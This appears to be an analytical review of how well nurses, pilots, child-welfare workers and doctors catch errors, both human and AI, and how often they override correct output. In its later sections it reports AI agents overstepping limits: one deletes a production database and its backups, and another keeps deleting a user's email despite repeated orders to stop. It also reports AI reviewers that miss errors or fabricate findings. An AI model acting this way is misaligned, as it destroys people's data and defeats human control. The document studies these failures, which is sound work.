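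Penda's results may also understate what AI can do now, because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's models are far more capable. A better model should give bad advice less often, but it still cannot use information that nobody has entered. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which the tool could not have helped, because the clinician had never recorded the details it needed or the patient had left early.

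### When the checker shares the mistake

In the clinic studies, AI checked people's work. As AI does more of the work itself, organisations will want AI to check AI. This creates a risk of shared failure, where the checker misses an error for the same reason the first system made it. If the hospital added a second model to review the gentamicin order, that model would rely on the same recorded weight and approve the dose. Buying the second model from a different company might help with errors of reasoning, but not with an incorrect weight in the patient's record.

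The checker, like any other layer, should be judged by how many of the drafting model's own errors it catches. Suppose it misses 10% of the errors that testers invent and plant, but 60% of those that the drafting model makes by itself. Of the 200 wrong orders in a month, 120 would get past it, rather than the 20 expected from the test. To get a realistic figure, the hospital would have to collect the drafting model's real errors, including ones that neither model flagged, and count how many the checker catches.

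Humans and machines can also make the same mistake, as when Penda's earlier tool endorsed errors in a clinician's notes. They do better when each has information that the other lacks. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, which she had passed over, and advised checking his heart. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, which the AI could not have heard, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

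Engineers can give machines some of this independent information. A checker connected to a scale in the bed would catch the gentamicin error as well as the nurse did, and would not get tired. But somebody has to think of connecting the scale, so the method works best for kinds of failure people already know about.

### Failures that thousands of tests missed

A study of an AI agent system in daily use shows how hard it can be to anticipate failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, built and runs on a single computer. The assistant uses models from eight providers to carry out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and sending summaries. At the end of the study, it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks of its rules and settings.

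Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong while every automated indicator showed that the system was fine. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading what the system sent and noticing something odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow or had not arrived.

In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a bug saved the error messages where the system expected notes. A language model meant to find themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it in a routine digest. The tests had not caught this because each part of the system was doing roughly what its programmers intended.

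The 70% figure does not mean that people are generally better than tests at finding failures, because Wu's sample leaves out failures that the automated checks caught in time. It also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the end, and people may be just as bad as tests at finding those. The figures come from one system, whose user was unusually attentive and had also designed it. A nurse who had never seen the code might have noticed that a summary was wrong but would have had more trouble finding out why. Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the failures themselves.

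Wu also had an AI model review the assistant's output every day. The reviewer found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had a bug and at one point reported that text had been cut off when it had not. Wu warns that such a reviewer can fail in all the same ways as the system it reviews.

Automated checks worked much better once someone had found a problem. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. This supports a version of the engineering view in which people find new kinds of failure and engineers then add checks so that people don't have to catch the same kinds again.

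The new checks need testing as well. For months, 67 of Wu's checks passed every time because a software mistake kept them from running any code. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check and seeing that the check didn't go off.

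## How many errors frontline workers catch in hospitals and cockpits

The most careful counts of errors caught by frontline workers come from hospitals, and most date from before AI. They mainly cover human mistakes, such as a doctor prescribing too much of a drug or a nurse setting a pump to the wrong rate. For airlines, the evidence comes from observers who watch crews on ordinary flights. The hospital and airline evidence is the best-measured precedent for catching AI errors.

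### Two Boston hospitals in 1993

For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues studied 11 medical and surgical units at two Boston teaching hospitals for six months. They counted only medication errors that injured a patient or could have done so. They found 334 such errors, and staff intercepted 91 of them.

| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors | Injured a patient | Got through without injury | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
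|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 87 | 156 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the 91 interceptions and pharmacists made 12%. Nurses therefore caught about 78 of the 334 errors, or about 23%.

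The nurses still caught 55 of the doctors' 130 ordering errors. Pharmacists caught 8, and the other 67 (52%) got through. Without the nurses' catches, up to 122 (94%) would have got through. The number might have been lower, because a pharmacist, another doctor or the patient could have noticed some of the 55. Doctors might also have taken more care if they had known that no nurse would check their orders.

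The number of injuries the nurses prevented is harder to estimate. Of the 67 ordering errors that got through, 41 injured a patient. At that rate, about 34 of the 55 errors that nurses caught would also have caused injuries. This estimate could be too high, because errors that injure someone are more likely to be noticed than harmless ones. It could also be too low if the nurses mostly caught the most dangerous orders.

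Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered (70%), but only 28 of the 80 other ordering errors (35%). Nurses who give the same drugs every day know the usual doses, which probably helped them catch the wrong ones. Staff also stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients.

### How the researchers found the errors

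Every day, nurse investigators read every patient's record and visited every unit at least once to ask staff about errors. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed the people involved. The researchers promised confidentiality and no disciplinary action. This method was much more thorough than waiting for incident reports, but it could still miss errors in two ways.

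If a doctor phoned in a wrong order and the nurse objected before writing it down, the record showed only the corrected order, so the catch was not counted. Leape and colleagues therefore thought that the true interception rate "may well be considerably higher". But they also acknowledged that they had missed some errors, and counting errors that nobody noticed would lower the rate. The study cannot establish which effect was larger. Li and colleagues found a rate of only 26% for potentially serious prescribing errors, but they studied children in different hospitals and used different definitions, so the gap between 48% and 26% does not show that one study was wrong.

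Staff in the Boston study caught nearly half of the known, serious ordering errors, although these were much rarer than the targets in Wolfe's luggage experiment. Patients received roughly 700,000 doses during the study, and there was about one such error for every 5,400 doses. However, nurses also came across many minor mistakes that the study did not count, and these may have kept them alert.

### The last person has nobody behind them

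Nurses made about as many errors as doctors did, but staff intercepted only 2% of the errors nurses made when giving drugs, compared with 48% of ordering errors. Several people handled a doctor's order before the drug reached the patient, and each had a chance to notice a mistake. Nurses mostly worked alone, so if one set a pump to ten times the right rate, there was usually nobody to catch the error before it reached the patient.

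A nurse who draws up too much of a drug, notices and squirts some out has also caught an error, but she has little reason to tell a researcher about it. The 2% therefore mainly measures how often someone stopped an administration error that others could see. People may correct their own slips far more often.

The way Leape and colleagues counted errors also lowered the figure. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, they recorded three errors, because each person could have prevented the overdose. Some "administration errors" were therefore failures to catch someone else's mistake. The 334 errors came from 264 events, 55 of which involved errors at more than one stage. The 91 intercepted errors came from at most 91 events, so staff intercepted at most 34% of the events.

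This probably explains a small discrepancy with a companion paper from the same project. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995) also reports that staff intercepted 48% of errors at the ordering stage, but it gives 0% for administration instead of 2%. Its percentages of preventable injuries at the four stages add up to 100, which suggests that Bates and colleagues assigned each event to a single stage. Suppose a doctor ordered the wrong dose, one nurse prepared it and a second nurse stopped it. Bates and colleagues could have counted one intercepted ordering error, while Leape and colleagues could have counted one intercepted error at ordering and another at administration.

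Comparing the papers gives a rough estimate of how many administration errors began elsewhere. Bates and colleagues place 34% of the 70 preventable injuries, or about 24, at the administration stage. Leape and colleagues attribute 40 injury-causing errors to that stage, so in about 16 of them a nurse probably gave a drug that someone else had already got wrong. If the same share, 40%, of all 126 administration errors began elsewhere, nurses made about 76 of their own. Even if both interceptions were among those 76, the interception rate would be under 3%, so the counting method accounts for little of the drop from 48%.

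Newer counts from hospital reporting systems show a similar pattern. In *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, most reported prescribing errors never reached the patient, while most reported administration errors did. *Enhancing Interprofessional Team Performance to Prevent Medication Errors in Emergency Care* covers one emergency department over two three-month periods in 2023 and 2024, before and after a training programme. Across both periods, 264 of the 265 recorded prescribing errors were near misses, compared with 7 of 18 administration errors and 7 of 25 pharmacy errors.

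The database leaves out prescribing errors that nobody noticed, so the department may have caught a smaller share than 99.6%. The same caution applies to *Medication Management Service for Old Age Homes in Hong Kong*. Staff at one care home reported ten wrong doses among 9,504 when they checked the drugs, and corrected all ten in time. They reported none when they gave the drugs, but they may have missed or not reported mistakes at the bedside.

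Pharmacists sometimes catch more errors than nurses do. *The Extent of Medication Errors During Hajj* reports that over ten days in Saudi Arabia in July 2022, pharmacists identified about 77% of 43 medication errors and nurses identified the rest. More than half of the errors came from the outpatient department, where patients often collect their drugs from a pharmacist without a nurse being involved. Nurses' position between the pharmacy and the patient was probably a major reason they made a large share of the catches in Boston.

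### Watching nurses and asking them

Researchers who watch nurses at work can see caught errors that nobody would write down. For *Recovery from medical errors*, Rothschild, Hurley and colleagues (2006) spent 150 hours watching nurses in a ten-bed coronary care unit at a teaching hospital. They collected data on 147 days, and also asked staff for reports and used the hospital's incident reports.

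The study counted 142 errors that nurses had recovered, meaning that they had either stopped the error or limited its harm. Nurses stopped 98 of them (69%) before they reached the patient. The study left out errors that nurses missed, so the 69% is not the share of all errors that nurses stop in time.

Observers saw 86 of the recovered errors, about one every hour and 45 minutes of observation. The reports added only 56, although the researchers collected data on 147 days. Coronary care nurses look after very few patients at a time and watch them closely, so the observed rate may not apply to an ordinary ward.

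Surveys reach more nurses but depend on memory and on what each nurse considers an error. In *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010) found that nearly a quarter of the errors the surveyed nurses had helped prevent counted as potentially lethal. The answers show that nurses believe they stop very serious errors, but not how many patients would have died otherwise, since someone else might have caught the error or the patient might have survived it.

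Medical-surgical nurses who answered an online survey recalled catching an average of 22 errors each in three months. Only 11% of the nurses invited responded, and those who take pride in catching errors may have been more likely to do so. The survey asked how often they had caught each of 25 kinds of error: never, once, two to five times, or more than five times. The researchers counted "two to five" as three and "more than five" as six, so the average depends partly on that conversion.

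A daily logbook should make nurses less reliant on memory. *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors* summarises a study in which Ann Rogers and colleagues asked 502 critical care nurses to keep one for 28 days. The nurses recorded 367 errors, or about one per nurse every five or six weeks, and nearly two thirds of the nurses recorded none. The surveyed nurses may have remembered more catches than they had made, or tired nurses with logbooks may not have written everything down.

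The published rates vary too much to average. *Nurses' role in medical error recovery* (Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan, 2016) reviews the research and reports estimates of up to one error per shift. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* cites rates from one error a week to two per eight-hour shift for critical care nurses, and 11 errors per operation for operating-room nurses, a count that must include many small lapses. Leape and colleagues counted only errors that could injure someone and found 334 among about 4,000 admissions.

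None of these counts of catches includes a reliable total of the errors that nurses missed, so none gives an interception rate.

### Working conditions and interception

*Nurses' Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors* (Flynn, Liang and colleagues, 2012) tested whether nurses catch more errors when their hospital supports them. The study surveyed 686 nurses on 82 medical and surgical units in 14 New Jersey hospitals and compared their answers with eight months of reported errors.

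*Examining the Impact of Nursing Structures and Processes on Medication Errors* asked how often nurses did four things that can reveal an existing error: compare the medication record with the patient's record at the start of a shift, find out why the patient needed each drug, ask doctors to rewrite orders that used improper abbreviations, and make sure that patients and families knew the drugs well enough to question a change. These practices came from interviews with 50 nurses.

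Nurses used these practices more often on units where they rated their working environment more supportive. The clearest links were with good relations between nurses and doctors and with the hospital's investment in training and quality. Units where nurses used the practices more often also reported fewer errors that reached patients. A one-point increase on the 4-to-20 scale was associated with 0.19 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days, or about 13% of the average of 1.42.

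Nursing hours per patient had no clear link with either the practices or the errors. Flynn and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have recorded the hours they paid for instead of the hours nurses worked. A supportive environment also had no clear direct link with reported errors. This might be because nurses who trust their managers report more errors, which would make a good unit look worse.

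The study's weakest point is its measure of errors, which came from incident reports. The average rate was only a quarter of an earlier national estimate, so staff probably left many errors unreported. The nurses also described their own habits and may have exaggerated them. Because the study was observational, the nurses who checked most carefully may also have worked on units that were safer for other reasons. Still, a hospital that wants nurses to question AI drafts has some reason to look at how its doctors respond when nurses challenge them.

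### How often airline crews deal with malfunctions

Airlines use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers watch crews on a sample of ordinary flights and record threats to safety, errors and how the crew handled them. PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, used audits of 9,155 flights worldwide in its 2013 report on cockpit automation. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned it and entered it into the flight computer. Observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights.

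The group concluded that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system "is designed to rely on that mitigation". For example, some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and airlines expect pilots to check them against another source. Regulators can also accept less precise equipment because they assume pilots will make up for its limits. Green warns about the same practice in government, where people accept a weaker system because a human will check it. Aviation's very low accident rate suggests that the approach can work, at least with well-trained crews.

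A NASA researcher, Jon Holbrook, tried to estimate how often pilots keep a malfunction from becoming an accident. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, called this a thought experiment and built it from three figures:

- Jets worldwide made 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents.
- Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, which would be about 310 of the 388.
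- Pilots manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million flights without an accident.

On these figures, crews successfully handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error. Holbrook gave this as a reason to follow Hollnagel's recommendation to study successes as well as failures. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019) adds that pilots see adapting to trouble as part of the job, so they have little reason to report it.

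The estimate is less reliable than its large numbers make it seem. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) traces the 20% to safety audits, which found that malfunctions posed a threat to managing the flight path on that share of flights. Such a threat can be minor. Many malfunctions need only a routine checklist, and the aircraft might have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. The audited flights also may not represent all 244 million. The 80% is the top of a 70% to 80% range from a 2001 review that included military accidents.

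Nobody has measured the share of malfunctions that would have ended in an accident without the crew. If it were more than about one in 157,000, crews would have prevented more accidents by handling malfunctions than human error helped to cause. The share seems likely to be higher than that, since malfunctions include engine failures and false instrument readings. But the calculation does not show whether a better automatic system could have handled the same malfunctions.

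Accident records are another indirect check on how well crews handle malfunctions. Chandra and colleagues report that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents that PARC/CAST reviewed and a threat in more than half of the major incidents. If crews usually handled dangerous malfunctions badly, malfunctions would probably be much more common in accidents than on normal flights, where the figure is 20%. But PARC/CAST reviewed only 26 accidents, so 15% is about four, and it chose cases that involved managing the flight path.

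Pilots also have to catch each other's errors. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) reports that crews whom auditors rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring had three times as many mismanaged errors as crews with good ratings. Some of this difference may be circular, because an auditor who has just watched a crew mishandle an error is likely to rate it lower. The guide also cites a US study of major airline accidents attributed to crew error, which found that poor monitoring or a failure to challenge a colleague played a part in 84% of them. The study left out flights on which a colleague caught the error in time, so the figure doesn't mean that monitoring usually fails.

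### Applying the figures to AI

AI errors, like human ones, should be easier to catch when they happen early in the process. An AI system that drafts orders does part of the doctor's job at the start, so pharmacists and nurses can still catch its errors. An AI system that controls an infusion pump does the nurse's job at the end, so a wrong rate may reach the patient before anyone notices unless the hospital adds another safeguard. Hospitals that automate the steps in between also remove people who might have caught an error. Computerized ordering, for instance, eliminates mistakes in copying orders by hand, but it also means that no one has to read an order closely enough to copy it.

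The interception rates are a poor guide to AI, which is likely to make a different mix of errors. In Boston, 36% of ordering errors happened because the doctor didn't know enough about the drug. A good AI system has information about the usual doses, so it should make fewer of these errors. Suppose it had prevented all 50 wrong doses and left the other 80 ordering errors unchanged. Staff would have intercepted 28 of those 80, and their interception rate would have fallen from 48% to 35% even though they were as careful as before. Patients would still have been safer, because 52 errors would have got through instead of 67.

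Some of the methods nurses use to catch human errors may also work less well on AI. *Strategies used by critical care nurses*, based on focus groups, lists eight ways nurses identify errors. One is knowing the patient, which is how the gentamicin nurse caught the wrong dose. This should work whether a doctor or an AI wrote the order. Another is knowing the "players", the other people involved in the patient's care. A nurse who knows that a doctor is new to the ward or has been up all night may check his orders more carefully. An AI system does not get tired, and the nurse may not know when a software update has changed how it behaves. She can still ask the doctor who approved the AI's draft order, but he may not know why the AI chose that dose.

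Aircraft malfunctions often set off an alert, and pilots have checklists for many of them, whereas a wrong order from an AI system usually looks like a correct one. The closest comparison in aviation is software that acts on false data. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, faulty data caused the flight computers to push the nose down twice, but the crew landed the aircraft. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, a false reading from one sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. Both crews tried to counter the software but lost control, and everyone on board died.

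Chandra and colleagues reviewed all three flights and two others. They concluded, in observations they describe as somewhat speculative, that experience helps crews manage a malfunction and that time pressure can make it harder. The crashes do show that people who notice a problem still have to work out its cause and stop it in time. Someone supervising software that acts within seconds doesn't have the time a nurse usually has to get an answer about a doubtful order before giving the drug.

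The hospital counts also leave out false overrides. Leape and colleagues counted the wrong orders that nurses stopped, but not the correct orders they questioned. Along with their 55 catches, the nurses may have made anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand unnecessary phone calls.

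## How many AI errors frontline workers catch, and how often they override correct output

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the call workers at its child welfare hotline a statistical model that estimated how much danger children were in. A software fault then showed wrong risk scores to workers who were deciding whether to investigate child abuse, which nobody could ethically do on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study what the workers did when the tool was wrong. The model was far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, but the decisions were real and the workers did not know about the fault.

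The tool used county records on welfare, crime and behavioural health to estimate the risk that each child named in a report would have to leave home after an investigation, and the risk that someone would report the child again. It turned each risk into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score. If any child's score for leaving home was 18 or more, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, though a worker could close it if a supervisor agreed.

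The fault made some searches of the records return zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or close to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports that workers could choose whether to investigate, which excluded allegations the law requires the county to investigate, such as sexual abuse.

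| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Showed a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Showed a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If workers had simply followed the score, the first two figures would be the same. Workers also seem to have recognised many of the most serious cases. Among families that should have had a mandatory mark, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

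Workers investigated 71% of such families after the tool arrived and 58% before, so they were not just ignoring it. But if the mark persuaded them to investigate more of these families, they should have investigated fewer of those whose mark was missing, and no drop appeared. Perhaps something else about their work changed at the same time, or perhaps there were too few badly underestimated families to detect a difference.

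Workers were much worse at correcting overestimates. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overestimated families about as often as correctly scored ones, and they investigated more than half of the families the tool marked by mistake. They may have had good reason to favor investigating, since an unnecessary investigation usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger.

The corrected score is also a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. However, investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the displayed score had underestimated and 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they did not visit.

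De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons the workers did well. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. The study could not show whether workers hired later would do as well, or whether explaining each score would have helped. An explanation might have helped workers spot the wrong inputs, but they might also have trusted it and stopped looking at the records.

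The workers corrected individual cases without discovering the fault, so the tool kept giving other families the wrong scores. A worker who saw a low score for a troubled family could treat it as an ordinary mismatch between the score and their own judgment, because nobody expected the tool to be right every time. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had looked for patterns in the low-scoring families that workers kept choosing to investigate.

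### Doctors who check AI drafts

Generative AI makes different kinds of errors than a risk score does, and some are much easier to catch than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from an October 2026 medRxiv preprint. A paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from templates or one that an AI model drafted for a doctor to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

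The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just examined a child can easily spot when a model has recorded an examination that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to notice because the sentence may still read well. For example, "D/C" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", so a model could turn a list of medicines to take home into a list of medicines to stop. To catch that error, the doctor would have to check the original note or stop to think about what the child needs.

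The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of these 44 errors remained. Yesil therefore recommends comparing unedited drafts with the final records instead of counting edits. The trial's raters judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be seriously consequential. That is reassuring about this department, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

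*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a smaller study of emergency doctors in South Korea, supports the same conclusion. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each used this draft to write a note, and all but the least experienced removed the false details. The drafts also left out six details. When the same doctors wrote notes for those cases without AI, they left out the same detail in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers took this as a sign that the details were unimportant, but it may also mean that doctors checking an AI draft are unlikely to notice omissions they often make themselves.

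In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with each error properly, so only 25% to 35% dealt with it properly. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* also reports that at least 13 missed each one. Medical Economics reported that 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

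Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unchanged, so some of them barely checked. But by these figures, four to eight doctors edited each wrong draft and still left the error in. Three quarters of the doctors also said the drafts were safe.

More than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so the rarity of errors does not explain this result. If errors are less common in practice, doctors may catch an even smaller share of them. However, the patients were fictional. A doctor who knows a patient may notice that a reply doesn't account for her kidney disease, and doctors have more reason to worry about the consequences when patients are real.

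Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, cites a 2018 study by Li Zhou and colleagues of notes produced by speech recognition. Professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before the doctors signed them, which reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Correcting text was the transcriptionists' job, and they had the doctor's dictation to compare it with. The errors were also so common that nobody could have expected a clean draft.

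AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the notes, and they now also decide what to include. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use them. Of these, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, and 41% said they correct nearly every note. They reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. The survey cannot measure how many errors the doctors missed, and doctors may find it hardest to remember exactly what everyone said in the kinds of consultation where scribes make more errors.

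### Nurses who see a wrong prediction

A doctor can compare a draft with what happened during a visit, but someone checking a prediction has to judge the evidence behind it, because the predicted event has not happened yet. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that tested how well people do this. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods showed 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases each.

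Participants rated how concerned they were that each patient would need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate of the risk, its notes on the relevant data, or both. Good performance meant being more concerned about patients who had an emergency than about those who did not.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. Performance here is the gap between participants' average concern ratings for emergencies and for other patients. For example, if participants without AI rate emergencies 7 and other patients 4, the gap is 3 points. If they do 60% better, the gap grows to 4.8. If they do 100% worse, it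 disappears, and if they do 120% worse, they are slightly more concerned about the patients who are fine.

The misleading predictions hurt participants' performance even in cases they had found easy without AI. The AI's notes made little difference, although some highlighted data that contradicted its prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. The researchers concluded that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right, and do not think laziness was the cause.

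The AI could still have helped on average. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, participants would do better with AI as long as fewer than about a third were misleading. But an average gives every change in the ratings equal weight, and a patient can die if staff fail to recognise an emergency. The researchers therefore want hospitals to test staff and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between, and to report the results separately. They have an interest in this approach because they developed a method for it, but a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the study's main finding.

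The hotline workers coped with wrong scores much better than these participants, and the reason is not obvious. It may be that the workers had talked to the caller. The tool never used that conversation, so its fault could not affect what they learned from it. Participants in the experiment had only a screen, and the AI's prediction stood out most on it. Experience seems a less likely explanation. The hotline workers had done the job before the tool arrived, while 97% of the participants were students, but AI Frontiers reports that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The experiment's headline figures also come from the AI's worst predictions, whereas most of the county's scores were nearly right.

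The experiment probably underestimates what bedside nurses can do, because they can look at the patient. It simulated remote patient monitoring, so it may be a fair test for nurses who do that job.

### Failures that users do not point out

Many organisations judge an AI system by complaints and corrections, which works only if people react when something goes wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such reactions in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, they classified 62,557 of the conversations as having gone wrong. In 79% of these, the model detected no overt sign from the user that there was a problem. The figure was 50% for those in which the user wrote more than once.

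These users were members of the public, not frontline professionals, and most had no duty to check the answers. They may also have noticed failures without reporting them. The most common pattern was that the user left abruptly, and some may have done so because the answer was useless. Many of the other users sent only one message, so they had no chance to react within the conversation. The 79% is therefore better evidence of what developers can learn from complaints than of what people notice.

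Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%, but the great majority of failures were still invisible. The improvement is important, but the second result was almost guaranteed, because no user saw the new answers.

Potts and Sudhof's comparison of subjects is more relevant to frontline work. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Potts and Sudhof suggest that many of these users were experts willing to object. Users seldom objected in some other subjects, which could mean that they had accepted wrong answers.

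AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, can do harm before anyone can object. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases, using a broad definition of agents that includes chatbots. In 152 of the incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. For instance, the coding agent Lovable wrote a security check backwards, so it admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

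In about another 60 cases, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. The categories overlap, so some incidents may be counted twice. For example, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so even a user watching closely could hardly have stopped it. In 42 incidents, people tried to step in and failed. In one of these, an alignment director at Meta repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email, but it kept going until she reached her computer and shut it down.

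The databases record public failures, so Wang and colleagues warn that their counts do not show how common each kind is. They also excluded cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm. If a worker stopped an agent in time and nobody was hurt, the case would probably never have reached the databases. The study can therefore show ways interception fails, but not how often people succeed.

### How often people reject correct output

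Overrides of correct output are hard to count because usually no one knows how the rejected option would have turned out. An employer does not learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a court does not learn whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a way around this problem for hiring. In a 2018 paper they studied 15 companies that had introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and green applicants tended to stay longest once hired. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, their workers should have stayed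 at least as long as other managers' workers.

The researchers found no sign that managers made exceptions to hire more productive workers who would leave early. Their results show that the bad exceptions outweighed the good ones, not that every exception was a mistake. The managers had met the applicants, but additional information is not enough if a person gives it too much weight.

In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation, which they could override, when deciding whether to keep defendants in jail before trial. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened to similar defendants whom stricter judges detained. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and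 most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. A court could in principle identify these judges and let only them override the algorithm, but it would need a long record of each judge's decisions. A defendant might also reasonably object if his judge had no power to consider his circumstances.

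These studies are consistent with the findings from Allegheny County, because an algorithm can be wrong in different ways. The county's tool had wrong facts about some families, and a worker could find the right ones. The bail algorithm and the hiring test could have correct facts and still make a prediction that did not come true, because people's behaviour is hard to predict. A judge who overrides a sound prediction on a hunch will usually make things worse, even though the algorithm is sometimes wrong.

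The hotline workers also overrode many correct marks. They closed 43% of the reports that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory. They probably closed about 29% of the correctly marked reports, since they investigated about 71% of the families who should have had a mark, whatever the screen showed. If a tool marked 1,000 reports and 100 of the marks were wrong, workers overriding at these rates would reject 43 wrong marks and 261 correct ones, or about six correct marks for every wrong one.

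Some of those 261 decisions would be reasonable, because the score measures only risk. A worker might close a report because the county had investigated the same family a few weeks earlier, even if the score was correct. Still, the example shows why a record of successful overrides is weak evidence that workers can tell good output from bad.

In Agweyu and colleagues' trial of generative AI at Penda Health, clinicians completely disregarded 16% to 25% of the correct red alerts, by a rough estimate. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians had disregarded 232 of the 1,000. At most 82 of those could have been bad alerts, so clinicians rejected between 150 and 232 good ones.

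Of the 716 responses that the physicians thought unjustified, at most 195 fully followed the alert. In the other 521 or more, clinicians ignored some or all of the advice without good reason, in the physicians' view. That is a lot of good advice to ignore, although reviewers who have not met the patients may overrate an AI's suggestions, as the study in Kano found.

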